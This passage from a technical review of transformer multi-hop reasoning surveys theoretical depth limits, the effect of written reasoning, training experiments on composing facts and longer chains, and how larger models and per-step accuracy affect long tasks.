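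Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

With one more layer, a very small network can do it. So can a one-layer network that writes out the L intermediate results.

As in the one-layer proof, Chen and colleagues treat the parts of the prompt as people who exchange messages, with one round per layer. The people who hold the tables reply to requests from later in the prompt but remember nothing about them, because a decoder's earlier positions can't read later text. The largest table comes first in the prompt, but the solver needs it last. Round by round, Chen and colleagues track a set of tables that the later people can't yet tell apart. After L rounds, the last person has received the same messages for many versions of the largest table, even though those versions give different answers.

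This was the first limit on multi-layer decoders that didn't depend on an unproved conjecture. It shows that depth matters in principle, but it doesn't apply to prompts of realistic length. For two layers of the size in the earlier example, Hdp is 196,608, so the theorem applies only when the prompt length n is at least 196,608²⁵⁶, or about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens.

Two papers from 2026 apply similar methods to other designs. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* covers networks that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a substitute that takes less computation. If such a network is narrow enough, L − 1 ordinary layers can't compose L functions, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each one. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* covers state-space models, which process text in order with a fixed-size memory. Its bound on messages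 grows in proportion to the size of the tables if there are at least three more functions than rounds.

### Fixed depth and threshold circuits

Another approach covers networks with any fixed number of layers at more realistic widths, but it depends on conjectures. It compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1 (or, in another version, at most k). The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

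Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers, answers in one pass and uses numbers whose length in bits grows with log n, where n is the input length. The proof translates the network into a circuit. In every layer, each position multiplies some short numbers and averages the results over up to n positions. Threshold gates can count, so a circuit of fixed depth can take this average. Stacking L such circuits multiplies the depth by L, but it still doesn't depend on n. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real network uses.

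One problem that might lie outside TC⁰ starts with five cups in a row and a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges all five. The task is to say where every cup ends up. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can do this for lists of any length when there are four cups, but theorists believe that none can when there are five.

The table lists four problems and, for each, the conjecture that, if true, means a transformer can't solve it in a single pass. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. L contains those that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, and NL is a version of L in which the computer may guess. P contains those that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

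| Problem | Outside TC⁰ if |
| --- | --- |
| Track five cups through n rearrangements | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Decide whether two points in a network of two-way links are connected | TC⁰ ≠ L |
| Decide whether a path of one-way arrows leads from one point to another | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| Work out the output of a given logic circuit | TC⁰ ≠ P |

The assumption in the first row is the strongest. Each of these classes contains the one before it, so if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, it also differs from the other three. *Let Me Think!* (2025) calls the conjecture in the second row common. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved even the weakest assumption, in the last row.

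Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰ if the precision of its numbers stays fixed as the prompt grows. AC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits that have fixed depth and can't count. Tracking five cups is provably outside AC⁰, so in this case the limit on tracking cups doesn't depend on a conjecture.

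These results explain fewer of the experimental failures than one might expect. Peng and colleagues suggest that a related theorem largely explains the failures that Dziri and colleagues found, but it can't explain those in long multiplication, because multiplying two whole numbers is in TC⁰. The problem in the third row of the table closely resembles the branching graphs that Rameshkumar and colleagues used, but the limit applies only to models that can't write as they search, and their reasoning models could. Merrill and Sabharwal also list the problem of deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given string. Their result concerns grammars in which a symbol may turn into nothing, and the grammars that Petty and colleagues tested had no such rules.

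Another gap is that this theory counts a problem as solved only if the network gets every input right. A network that fails on one input in a million doesn't qualify, although no ordinary test would detect the failure. He and colleagues therefore study a task's ceiling, the best average accuracy that any fixed-depth threshold circuit can reach. For a version of the cup problem that uses 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements, they use a 2013 result by Miles and Viola to show that the ceiling approaches 1 in 60 as the list gets longer, which is no better than guessing. This limit must also depend on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, because otherwise some fixed-depth circuit would get every answer right.

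Not every current language model falls under the TC⁰ limit. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that networks combining attention with a certain kind of recurrent layer can solve every problem in NC¹, including the five-cups problem, if the prompt ends with enough blank tokens.

### What written reasoning adds

Each pass can read the tokens written in earlier passes, so writing T tokens lets a model run T passes in sequence instead of one. In the cups example, the model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction, so each step takes only one rearrangement, however long the list of instructions is.

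Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The transformer can work through the circuit one gate at a time, writing down each gate's output for later gates to use. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of steps affects what a transformer can do.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
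| --- | --- |
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly P |

(For the second row, their original limit was L, and later work lowered it to TC⁰.)

The last two rows come from simulating a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The text doesn't include the tape, so the transformer has to work out which symbol the machine reads next. It adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol it wrote. The construction uses an idealised form of attention, in which the top-scoring positions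 share all the weight equally, and slightly modifies how the vectors are rescaled.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that blank tokens let a network do more work in parallel but no more steps in sequence, so the network remains within AC⁰ or TC⁰, depending on its precision. This fits Greenblatt's finding that filler numbers helped only up to three hops.

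He and colleagues proved that if a model's written reasoning is replaced with anything unrelated to its content, accuracy can't exceed the task's ceiling, however the model was trained. They confirmed this with small transformers that had learned to write out the running result of a list of rearrangements. The transformers answered correctly at every length from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the reasoning before the answer.

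They also erased the reasoning of open models with up to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH-500, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. The mathematics results are weaker evidence for the theory because nobody knows the ceiling of these tasks. When the researchers kept only the beginning of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

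Other theorems set lower limits on the number of steps a model needs. Peng and colleagues proved that a one-layer network needs at least on the order of √(n/Hdp) written steps to apply a function on n items repeatedly. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives lower limits for several basic algorithmic problems, in a simplified model where each head attends to one position at a time. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Yehudai and colleagues that, for one family of compositional questions, the number of written tokens must grow with the depth of the question. On tasks like these, a model that writes less as problems get harder will eventually fail, even if every step it writes is correct.

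In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that for any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, and any ε above zero, a transformer with r(n)^(1+ε) steps can solve problems that none can solve with r(n). Their proof starts by assuming the opposite, for example that every problem solvable in n^1.01 steps is also solvable in n. By adding blank symbols to the input, they show that every problem solvable in n^1.02 steps would then be solvable in n^1.01, and so on up to n⁹. Every problem solvable in n⁹ steps would therefore be solvable in n, which is false because theorists proved in the 1960s that a computer can solve more problems with enough extra time. The proof doesn't rely on any conjecture, but it doesn't identify which problems need the extra steps.

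### Long chains in few layers

The TC⁰ limit assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without bound. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that very few extra layers can be enough as inputs get longer. To find the combined effect of eight rearrangements, a network can combine them in pairs instead of applying them one at a time. In the first round it combines the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, which leaves four. The second round leaves two, and the third leaves one. Doubling the length of the chain adds only one more round.

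The construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n symbols, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A network with 29 layers can handle 64 symbols, and one with 77 layers can handle 262,144. The construction works for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do.

With a similar method, 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough to find out whether a path exists between two points in a graph of n points. A path of up to eight arrows leads from one point to another if up to four arrows lead from the first to some middle point, and up to four more lead from there to the second. For 128 points, 32 layers are enough, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens in the prompt, which is over two million.

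Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer can follow k pointers through a text using a number of layers proportional to log k. They also proved that transformers of limited width need that many layers, assuming a conjecture about computers that work in parallel and exchange messages between rounds. The conjecture is that such computers need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points.

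These results are compatible with the proof by Chen and colleagues that L layers aren't enough for L lookups, because the tasks differ in whether a network can combine rules before it knows what they will apply to. A thousand rearrangements of five cups combine into a single rearrangement, which fits easily into one vector, but a large table doesn't fit. In the task of Chen and colleagues, earlier positions also can't combine the lookups in advance, because each lookup needs a number that appears only at the end of the prompt. An encoder, in which every position can read the whole prompt, solves the same task with a number of layers proportional to log L.

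This method probably cannot solve some problems. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer with enough blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in NC, the class that parallel computers can solve quickly, when its layers are repeated a number of times that grows with a power of log n. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit takes many steps in sequence, which a transformer can carry out by writing out its reasoning.

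### From possible weights to trained ones

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of five-cup rearrangements and recorded the longest sequence each could handle with 95% accuracy. In the best runs, doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their construction. By their fitted line, 6 layers can handle about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven rearrangements.

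*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that transformers learn a general method for determining whether points in a graph are connected only if they train on the right data. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking such theorems to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

Large models do much less in a single pass than the constructions allow. In theory, a few dozen layers are enough to follow thousands of pointers through a prompt, but every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Those questions relied on facts stored in the weights, whereas the theorems about lookups concern facts in the prompt. None of the theorems predicts a limit at four hops, and the cause is more likely to be how training stores and links facts.

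The theorems do not set a chain depth at which a reasoning model must fail. If a computer can solve a problem in polynomial time, some transformer can solve it by writing enough steps, as long as the text fits in its context window. But the transformers in these proofs never make a mistake, while trained models make errors that compound over long chains, even on problems that written reasoning can solve in principle.

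## Training experiments: when chaining extends to new depths

Outsiders rarely know exactly what data a released model was trained on, so a question that looks new may have appeared in training. Researchers avoid this problem by training their own models, often small ones on invented data, and leaving out chosen combinations of rules or chain lengths. Some of these experiments test new combinations at a familiar depth, and others test longer chains than any in training.

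### SCAN and its length split

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known early test, SCAN, in 2018. In SCAN, a network translates commands into actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "walk around right" becomes a right turn and a step, repeated four times. When Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random between training and testing, their networks got over 99% of the test commands right. When they instead trained networks on commands that produce up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that produce 24 to 48, the best network got about 21% right.

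This length split mainly tests long outputs, which aren't the same as deep chains. "Jump opposite left twice and walk around right" produces 14 actions, and "jump around left twice and walk around right" produces 24. The two commands have the same grammatical structure, but only the 14-action one is short enough for the training set.

Later methods solved the split. In 2020, a network that controlled a symbolic stack machine got every command right. In 2022, Google researchers reached 99.7% with a language model given only 14 examples in its prompts, while ordinary chain-of-thought prompting scored 16%. Their method, least-to-most prompting, has the model break a long command into shorter ones and translate them in order, reusing each translation in the next.

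More data and larger models were less effective at the time. *-CFQ* (2020), which used questions about a database, found that extra training data kept helping with new combinations, but they remained difficult at every training size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues in which fine-tuning larger models generally either did not improve results on new combinations or made them worse.

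### Facts that a model has seen only on their own

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities. The training data also included two-hop statements, each of which combined two of the facts without naming the bridge entity they shared. The model saw 5% of the facts only on their own, never as part of a two-hop statement.

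After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new two-hop combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on new combinations of the ordinary facts rose to nearly 100%, a late improvement known as grokking. Accuracy on combinations of the isolated facts was still zero after two million steps.

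The delay depended on how many combinations the model saw. The ordinary facts allow about 722,000 two-hop combinations (0.95² × 2,000 × 20 × 20, since each entity has 20 relations). The run just described included about 38% of them. With about 95% of them, the model got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio of two-hop statements to facts the same made no real difference. A larger model needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved much the same.

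Wang and colleagues examined the network's layers to find out why it could not combine the isolated facts. The lower layers look up the first fact, and the upper layers look up the second. The network can therefore use a fact as the second hop only if the upper layers store it too, and training does not reinforce storing it there unless the fact appears as a second hop in some training statement. Without that second copy, the network can identify the bridge entity in its middle layers and still fail to retrieve the second fact, much as Biran and colleagues suggested for the open models they studied.

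The same account explains the delay. A network that memorises every training statement in the 38% run must store about 314,000 items, while one that looks up two facts in turn needs to store at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, gradually favours the more compact method. Stronger weight decay did speed up the switch to that method.

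Another task shows that the difficulty comes from doing the lookups one after the other. When the model had to say which of two entities was older, it learned to handle the isolated facts as well. It can look up both ages at once, in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

### The number of combinations

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of experiment to four hops. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". Each question chained two, three or four of 20 relations, and the model had to answer immediately. The test questions had the same number of hops as the training questions, so only their combinations were new.

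| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest training set that worked | Accuracy | Accuracy with the next smaller set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | Not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% (100,000 questions) |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% (1,000,000 questions) |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many training questions. The exact factor is uncertain because the researchers tried only a few training-set sizes. On a smaller set of people and relations, it was four or five. But the required share of all possible questions fell, from at most 50% to at most 12.5% for the four-hop model. That model couldn't have answered questions it hadn't seen by memorising the training questions.

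Yao and colleagues attribute the need for more training data to the number of possible relation combinations rather than the number of facts in each chain. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough again. This is good evidence, but it doesn't fully separate the two causes. If every question begins with the same two relations, a network can learn them as a single operation, so the restriction could shorten the chain as well as reduce the number of combinations.

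A model trained first on two-hop questions, with three-hop and then four-hop questions added later, needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Including the 132,000 shorter questions, the total was still almost nine times smaller. Mixing the same shorter questions in from the start did not reduce the number of four-hop questions needed. Capone found that training order had a similar effect on grid operations.

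More hops also required more layers. With training sets large enough for the 12-layer model, a network needed three layers to pass 90% accuracy on two hops, four layers for three hops and five for four. Three-layer networks scored 96% on two hops, 55% on three and 38% on four. Compounding the per-hop accuracy implied by the two-hop score would predict 94% on three hops and 92% on four, so too few layers can produce a cliff in the strict sense, though the shallow networks might have done better with more training. Inside the 12-layer model, each successive bridge entity appeared in a higher layer.

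Yao and colleagues also prove that a transformer needs at least k/(8pdH) layers for k hops in the worst case, where p is the precision in bits, d the number of hidden units and H the number of heads. They assume that where the model attends doesn't depend on the person in the question. For a model the size of GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires no more than one layer for four hops. The evidence that real networks need five layers comes from the experiment.

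These training requirements may help explain why released models did so badly on Greenblatt's four-hop questions when they couldn't write anything down. Ordinary text contains many single facts but probably few worked examples of any particular four-hop combination.

### When scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built tasks by choosing a few modules from a larger set, trained ordinary feedforward networks on some of the combinations, and tested them on the rest. With more training tasks and larger networks, predictions on new combinations became almost perfect. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks' predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether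 the researchers described the task by a list of modules, a sentence or a set of examples.

They also prove that a network can approximate every task in such a family to within an error ε using a number of neurons proportional to

1/√ε + M,

where M is the number of modules. Doubling the number of modules therefore at most doubles the size of the network, although the number of possible combinations grows much faster.

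Success depends on which combinations the training set covers. Every module must appear in training, because a network can't learn a module it never encounters. The modules must also be connected. If A and B appear only with each other, and C and D only with each other, the training data don't show how A combines with C. Even a very large training set can therefore lack necessary modules or connections.

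This result is compatible with the failure that Wang and colleagues found. Redhardt and colleagues mostly studied tasks that combine modules into one small network by taking a weighted sum. Order doesn't matter in a sum, so a module plays the same part wherever it appears. But the two steps of a two-hop question do different things, and a standard transformer carries them out in different layers, so training has to cover every fact in every position where a question may need it. The scaling result is good evidence about new combinations, but it has little bearing on longer chains, because adding a module to the sum doesn't add a step that depends on the previous one.

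*COGITAO* (2025), which uses a set of visual reasoning tasks, found no significant improvement on new combinations when transformers grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. But the training set stayed at 100,000 examples, and Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks helped when there was enough data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reached the compatible conclusion that image models improved with more diverse training data, not simply with more of it.

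### Using the same layers again

When a network's upper layers lack facts that its lower layers have, one remedy is to share parameters between them. Wang and colleagues gave the first four layers and the last four identical parameters, so that whatever the network learned for the first hop was also available for the second. Their model then began to combine the isolated facts correctly, although it learned to do so much more slowly than with ordinary facts.

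A depth-recurrent transformer takes the idea further by running one block of layers repeatedly. Its parameters don't limit the number of repetitions, so a user can choose more for a harder problem. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained such models on short chains and tested them on longer ones.

One task was to decide whether a path of arrows leads from one point to another. The design lets information cross only one arrow per repetition, so a path of eight arrows needs at least eight repetitions. After training on paths of one to five arrows, the model answered perfectly on paths of up to eight, given enough repetitions. A standard transformer with a fixed number of layers and four times as many parameters scored 77% at six arrows and did no better than chance by eight.

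At ten arrows, the recurrent model also scored at chance, even with 20 repetitions. Compounding errors can't explain a fall from 100% at eight arrows to 50% at ten, so this is a cliff. More repetitions didn't move it, but doubling the network's width raised accuracy at ten arrows to 84%, while accuracy at twelve remained at chance. Repeating layers therefore extended the chain by a few steps but didn't produce a procedure that works regardless of length.

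The benefit also varied by task. On nested true-or-false expressions, a recurrent model trained to depth 8 stayed above 90% accuracy at depth 14, but a standard transformer with over six times as many parameters did slightly better on average beyond the training range. On family relationships described in shuffled sentences, the recurrent model trained on two to five steps scored at least 66% at six and seven steps but was close to chance by nine. The model had the most help on the path task, because the arrows directly determined which points could exchange information.

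Chen also found a case where more detailed feedback reduced accuracy. Normally the model received feedback only on its answer after the last repetition. When training also rewarded correct answers after every earlier repetition, even lightly, accuracy on paths of ten arrows fell from 84% to 50%. After a single repetition, a model can't determine whether a path of twelve arrows exists, yet these models were right 65% to 69% of the time. They had evidently learned to guess from other features of the graph, perhaps its number of arrows, so training did less to teach them to follow the path.

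### Copying solutions and earning rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, compared the two methods on string transformations much like the "planet" exercise. The model first learned the individual functions. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled it to solve longer combinations it had never practised, whereas fine-tuning on examples did not. The released data include 500,000 training problems at level one, 500,000 at level two and a test set for level eight.

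*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tested the objection that reinforcement learning may only make a model choose more often what it could already do. The experiment used a transformer whose entire earlier training consisted of known chains of symbol rewrites. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning the original model on its own successful attempts helped at first, but the improvement then levelled off, so practising on correct solutions doesn't account for the whole gain.

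Park, Kaur and Arora found similar results in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, which used the number game Countdown, where a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to problems with more numbers than those in training. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* explains such gains by treating a solution as a series of choices among reusable pieces. In this account, reinforcement learning recombines the pieces, while fine-tuning stays close to the solutions seen in training.

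But fine-tuned models can sometimes solve chains longer than any they trained on. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on written solutions to chains of 8, 16 or 24 additions, subtractions and multiplications, with all results reduced modulo 23. The models could then solve chains of up to 104 operations if the training solutions used steps of a suitable size.

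Models trained on solutions that did two operations per step solved long chains with an even number of operations but stayed near chance on odd ones. A chain of 26 operations divides into 13 such steps, but a chain of 25 leaves one operation over, and the models had never seen a single operation by itself. They learned to split the double steps by trial and error during reinforcement learning on chains of 9, 11, 13 and 15 operations, with rewards only for correct final answers. This fixed the problem, and the improvement extended to odd chains of up to 103 operations.

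So the contrast that Yuan and colleagues drew is real, but it doesn't mean that training on rewards always generalises and training on examples never does. Fine-tuning works when the examples show every piece that a longer problem will need, in a form the model can repeat. Reinforcement learning can discover a missing piece, but only if some attempts succeed, because a model that never gets a problem right receives no reward to learn from.

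### From two hops to five

Stephen and Jha (2026) tried this with real knowledge in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*. They extracted relationships from a neuroscience textbook and turned chains of them into multiple-choice questions. They first trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on worked solutions to about 39,000 one-hop and two-hop questions. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more two-hop questions, rewarding correct answers and mentions of the concepts along the chain. The test had 1,000 questions each at three, four and five hops, and the models could reason in writing.

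| Model | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | 5 hops, compounded from 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 81.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 71% |
| After fine-tuning | 88.7% | 88.3% | 84.8% | 82% |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 79% |

Stephen and Jha conclude that reinforcement learning on two hops taught the model a way of chaining that carries over to five. The scores fit this claim but are weak evidence for it. The original model already answered 76.4% of the five-hop questions correctly, and fine-tuning alone raised this to 84.8%. Reinforcement learning added 3.2 points, barely more than chance would produce with 1,000 questions. It also gave the model 5,000 extra questions to practise on, and the researchers didn't test the effect of further fine-tuning on those questions instead.

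Every model in the table, including the two without reinforcement learning, did better at five hops than compounding predicts. This is probably because a solver can often answer without following the whole chain. In the published example, a long description of mice with poor fine motor control is followed by four options, and the model picks the right one largely by ruling out the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both the training and the test questions, so the trained models may also have benefited from training on questions in a similar style.

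### Written steps on broad and deep problems

Written reasoning raises the limits on what a transformer can compute, but the model still has to learn to write steps that work on problems longer than those it was trained on. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found that training on written steps sometimes makes longer problems harder for a model. They generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained some models to write the proof before the verdict and others to give the verdict immediately. They used statements with proofs up to the median length for training and statements with longer proofs for testing.

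The researchers compared four families of statements. Two were broad, with many different statements of any given size and generally short proofs. The other two were narrower:

- One asked whether a given statement appears in a list of statements joined by "or".
- The other asked about versions of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two. Its proofs were by far the longest.

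Models that wrote proofs usually did better than models that answered directly on the broad families, especially at larger sizes. The models that answered directly did better on the narrow families, by as much as 50 percentage points on the pigeonhole statements.

However, a question with a long proof can sometimes be answered without a long chain of reasoning. A solver can tell whether a statement appears in a list just by looking for it, even if the formal proof takes many steps. For some pigeonhole statements, it might be enough to compare the number of pigeons with the number of holes, though the restrictions on which holes a pigeon may use complicate this. The direct models' success is therefore not good evidence that they carried out deep chains internally, because they may have learned a short method that kept working as the proofs got longer.

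The models that wrote proofs failed mainly because, on deep problems, they often kept writing without reaching a verdict, which counted as an error. They generally made fewer wrong judgements of true and false than the direct models. Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary that two of the researchers published in November, instead emphasises that long reasoning dilutes the information needed for the answer. That explanation comes from a separate, much simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a line of symbols. Doubling the network's width allowed the direct model to learn lines twice as long, but the model with written steps could learn lines only about 1.4 times as long. Tong and colleagues caution that the larger models may fail for other reasons.

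Written steps had the opposite effect in Matsutani and colleagues' arithmetic chains, where they helped models go from 24 operations to as many as 104. Each step used the previous result and a relationship stated in the prompt, so a longer chain needed more steps of the same kind. The proofs, by contrast, came from a search that sometimes ran into a dead end and had to go back, so a model had to learn when to give up on a line of argument as well as how to continue it. Matsutani and colleagues also found that solutions extended to longer problems when the steps were written straight through from one end of the chain to the other, but not when they were grouped into a hierarchy.

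Tong and colleagues trained all their models to copy fixed proofs. Current reasoning models also learn from rewards for their own attempts, and those rewards can penalise a model for never reaching an answer. The result is a reason for caution about training on long solutions, but it doesn't show that current reasoning models would do better on deep problems if they answered immediately.

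## Larger models, longer reasoning, tools and checking

People use "scaling" to mean several changes. A developer can train a larger model on more data, which may reduce the errors it makes per step. They can let the model write more reasoning before it answers, so that it can take more steps in sequence, or give it external tools that take over some of the steps. They can also add a procedure that splits the work into many small calls, or one that checks the work and catches errors after the model has made them.

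### A task with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how long a model can carry out a plan, separately from whether it can think of one. They point out that the models in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test followed the correct plan for many moves before they went wrong, which suggests that the errors came from carrying it out.

In their main task, the prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The model keeps a running total that starts at zero. In each turn it receives one word, adds that word's number to the total and reports the result. If "blind" is 68 and "doubt" is −64, the model should report 68 after "blind" and then 4 after "doubt". The user supplies the words and the prompt contains the dictionary, so the model doesn't need to plan or recall facts from training. Each total depends on the previous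 one, so the chain depth is the number of turns.

The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 sequences each. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its sequences. That corresponds to an average per-step accuracy of at most about 95.5%, since 0.955¹⁵ is 0.50.

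Researchers tested the parts of the task separately to find the source of the errors. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two given numbers, however many turns they had already done. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. So the difficulty came mainly from keeping track of a changing total while doing something else.

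### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p). Differentiating this gives the number of extra steps that a small gain in p adds:

dH/dp ≈ 0.69/(1 − p)².

The error rate is squared in the denominator, so a given gain in accuracy adds about a hundred times as many steps when the error rate is ten times lower. The table shows the effect of a 0.1-percentage-point gain at three starting points.

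| Per-step accuracy | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% to 90.1% | 6.58 steps | 6.65 steps |
| 99% to 99.1% | 69 steps | 77 steps |
| 99.8% to 99.9% | 346 steps | 693 steps |

Sinha and colleagues use the compounding of errors across steps to question the idea that AI progress is slowing. METR found that the length of software task that the best agents complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months. If errors compound, each doubling requires the error rate per step to halve. Accuracy per step might then go from 99% to 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875%. On a test of single steps, each gain would be half the size of the last, even though the feasible task length was still doubling at the same rate.

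The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that p is the same at every step and that the model never repairs an error. The first assumption failed in the researchers' own experiment, where accuracy per turn fell as the sequences went on. If p falls with depth, improving first-step accuracy adds fewer turns than the formula predicts. The argument also shows only how much these small gains would help, not whether developers will keep finding them.

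Small error rates are also hard to detect on short tests. A model with a true single-step accuracy of 98% would get 100 first turns out of 100 right about 13% of the time, even though its horizon would be only 34 steps.

### Larger models

In both model families that Sinha and colleagues tested, larger models kept the running total correct for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. They did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family. The result is surprising because a larger model's extra knowledge doesn't help with this task, and most of the smaller models could already do a single step. Larger models also kept the total correct for longer when the models could reason in writing and received ten words per turn.

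Larger models may be more accurate because they do the same calculation in several ways, which averages out errors. The researchers tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote among many answers from a smaller model, but that helped much less than using a larger model.

Earlier work had found much smaller benefits from size. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, studied the translation of sentences into formal queries, with new combinations of familiar parts in the test set. They used T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and PaLM models with 8 to 540 billion. The effect of size depended on how they adapted a model to the task:

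- Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters usually gave flat results as models grew, or worse ones. One of the four datasets was an exception.
- When the model only saw examples in its prompt, larger models did better, but the largest one usually did worse than a much smaller fine-tuned model.
- Prompt tuning, which trains a few extra parameters and leaves the model itself unchanged, benefited more from size than fine-tuning did.

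One example shows how a larger model could do worse. Given "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest T5 correctly wrote a query that looks up the members of the user's team. The largest T5 instead created an event with the title "Team Meeting". Its training data had included very few requests that combined calendar events with questions about colleagues, and it had overfitted to the more common kind of request. The larger models did make fewer syntax errors, such as unbalanced parentheses.

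These results concern new combinations and adaptation methods from 2022, so they don't contradict the gains that Sinha and colleagues found on longer chains. They show that size alone doesn't guarantee better performance. Training also matters, since Yu and colleagues found that models of nearly equal size and factual knowledge differed widely in how well they combined facts.

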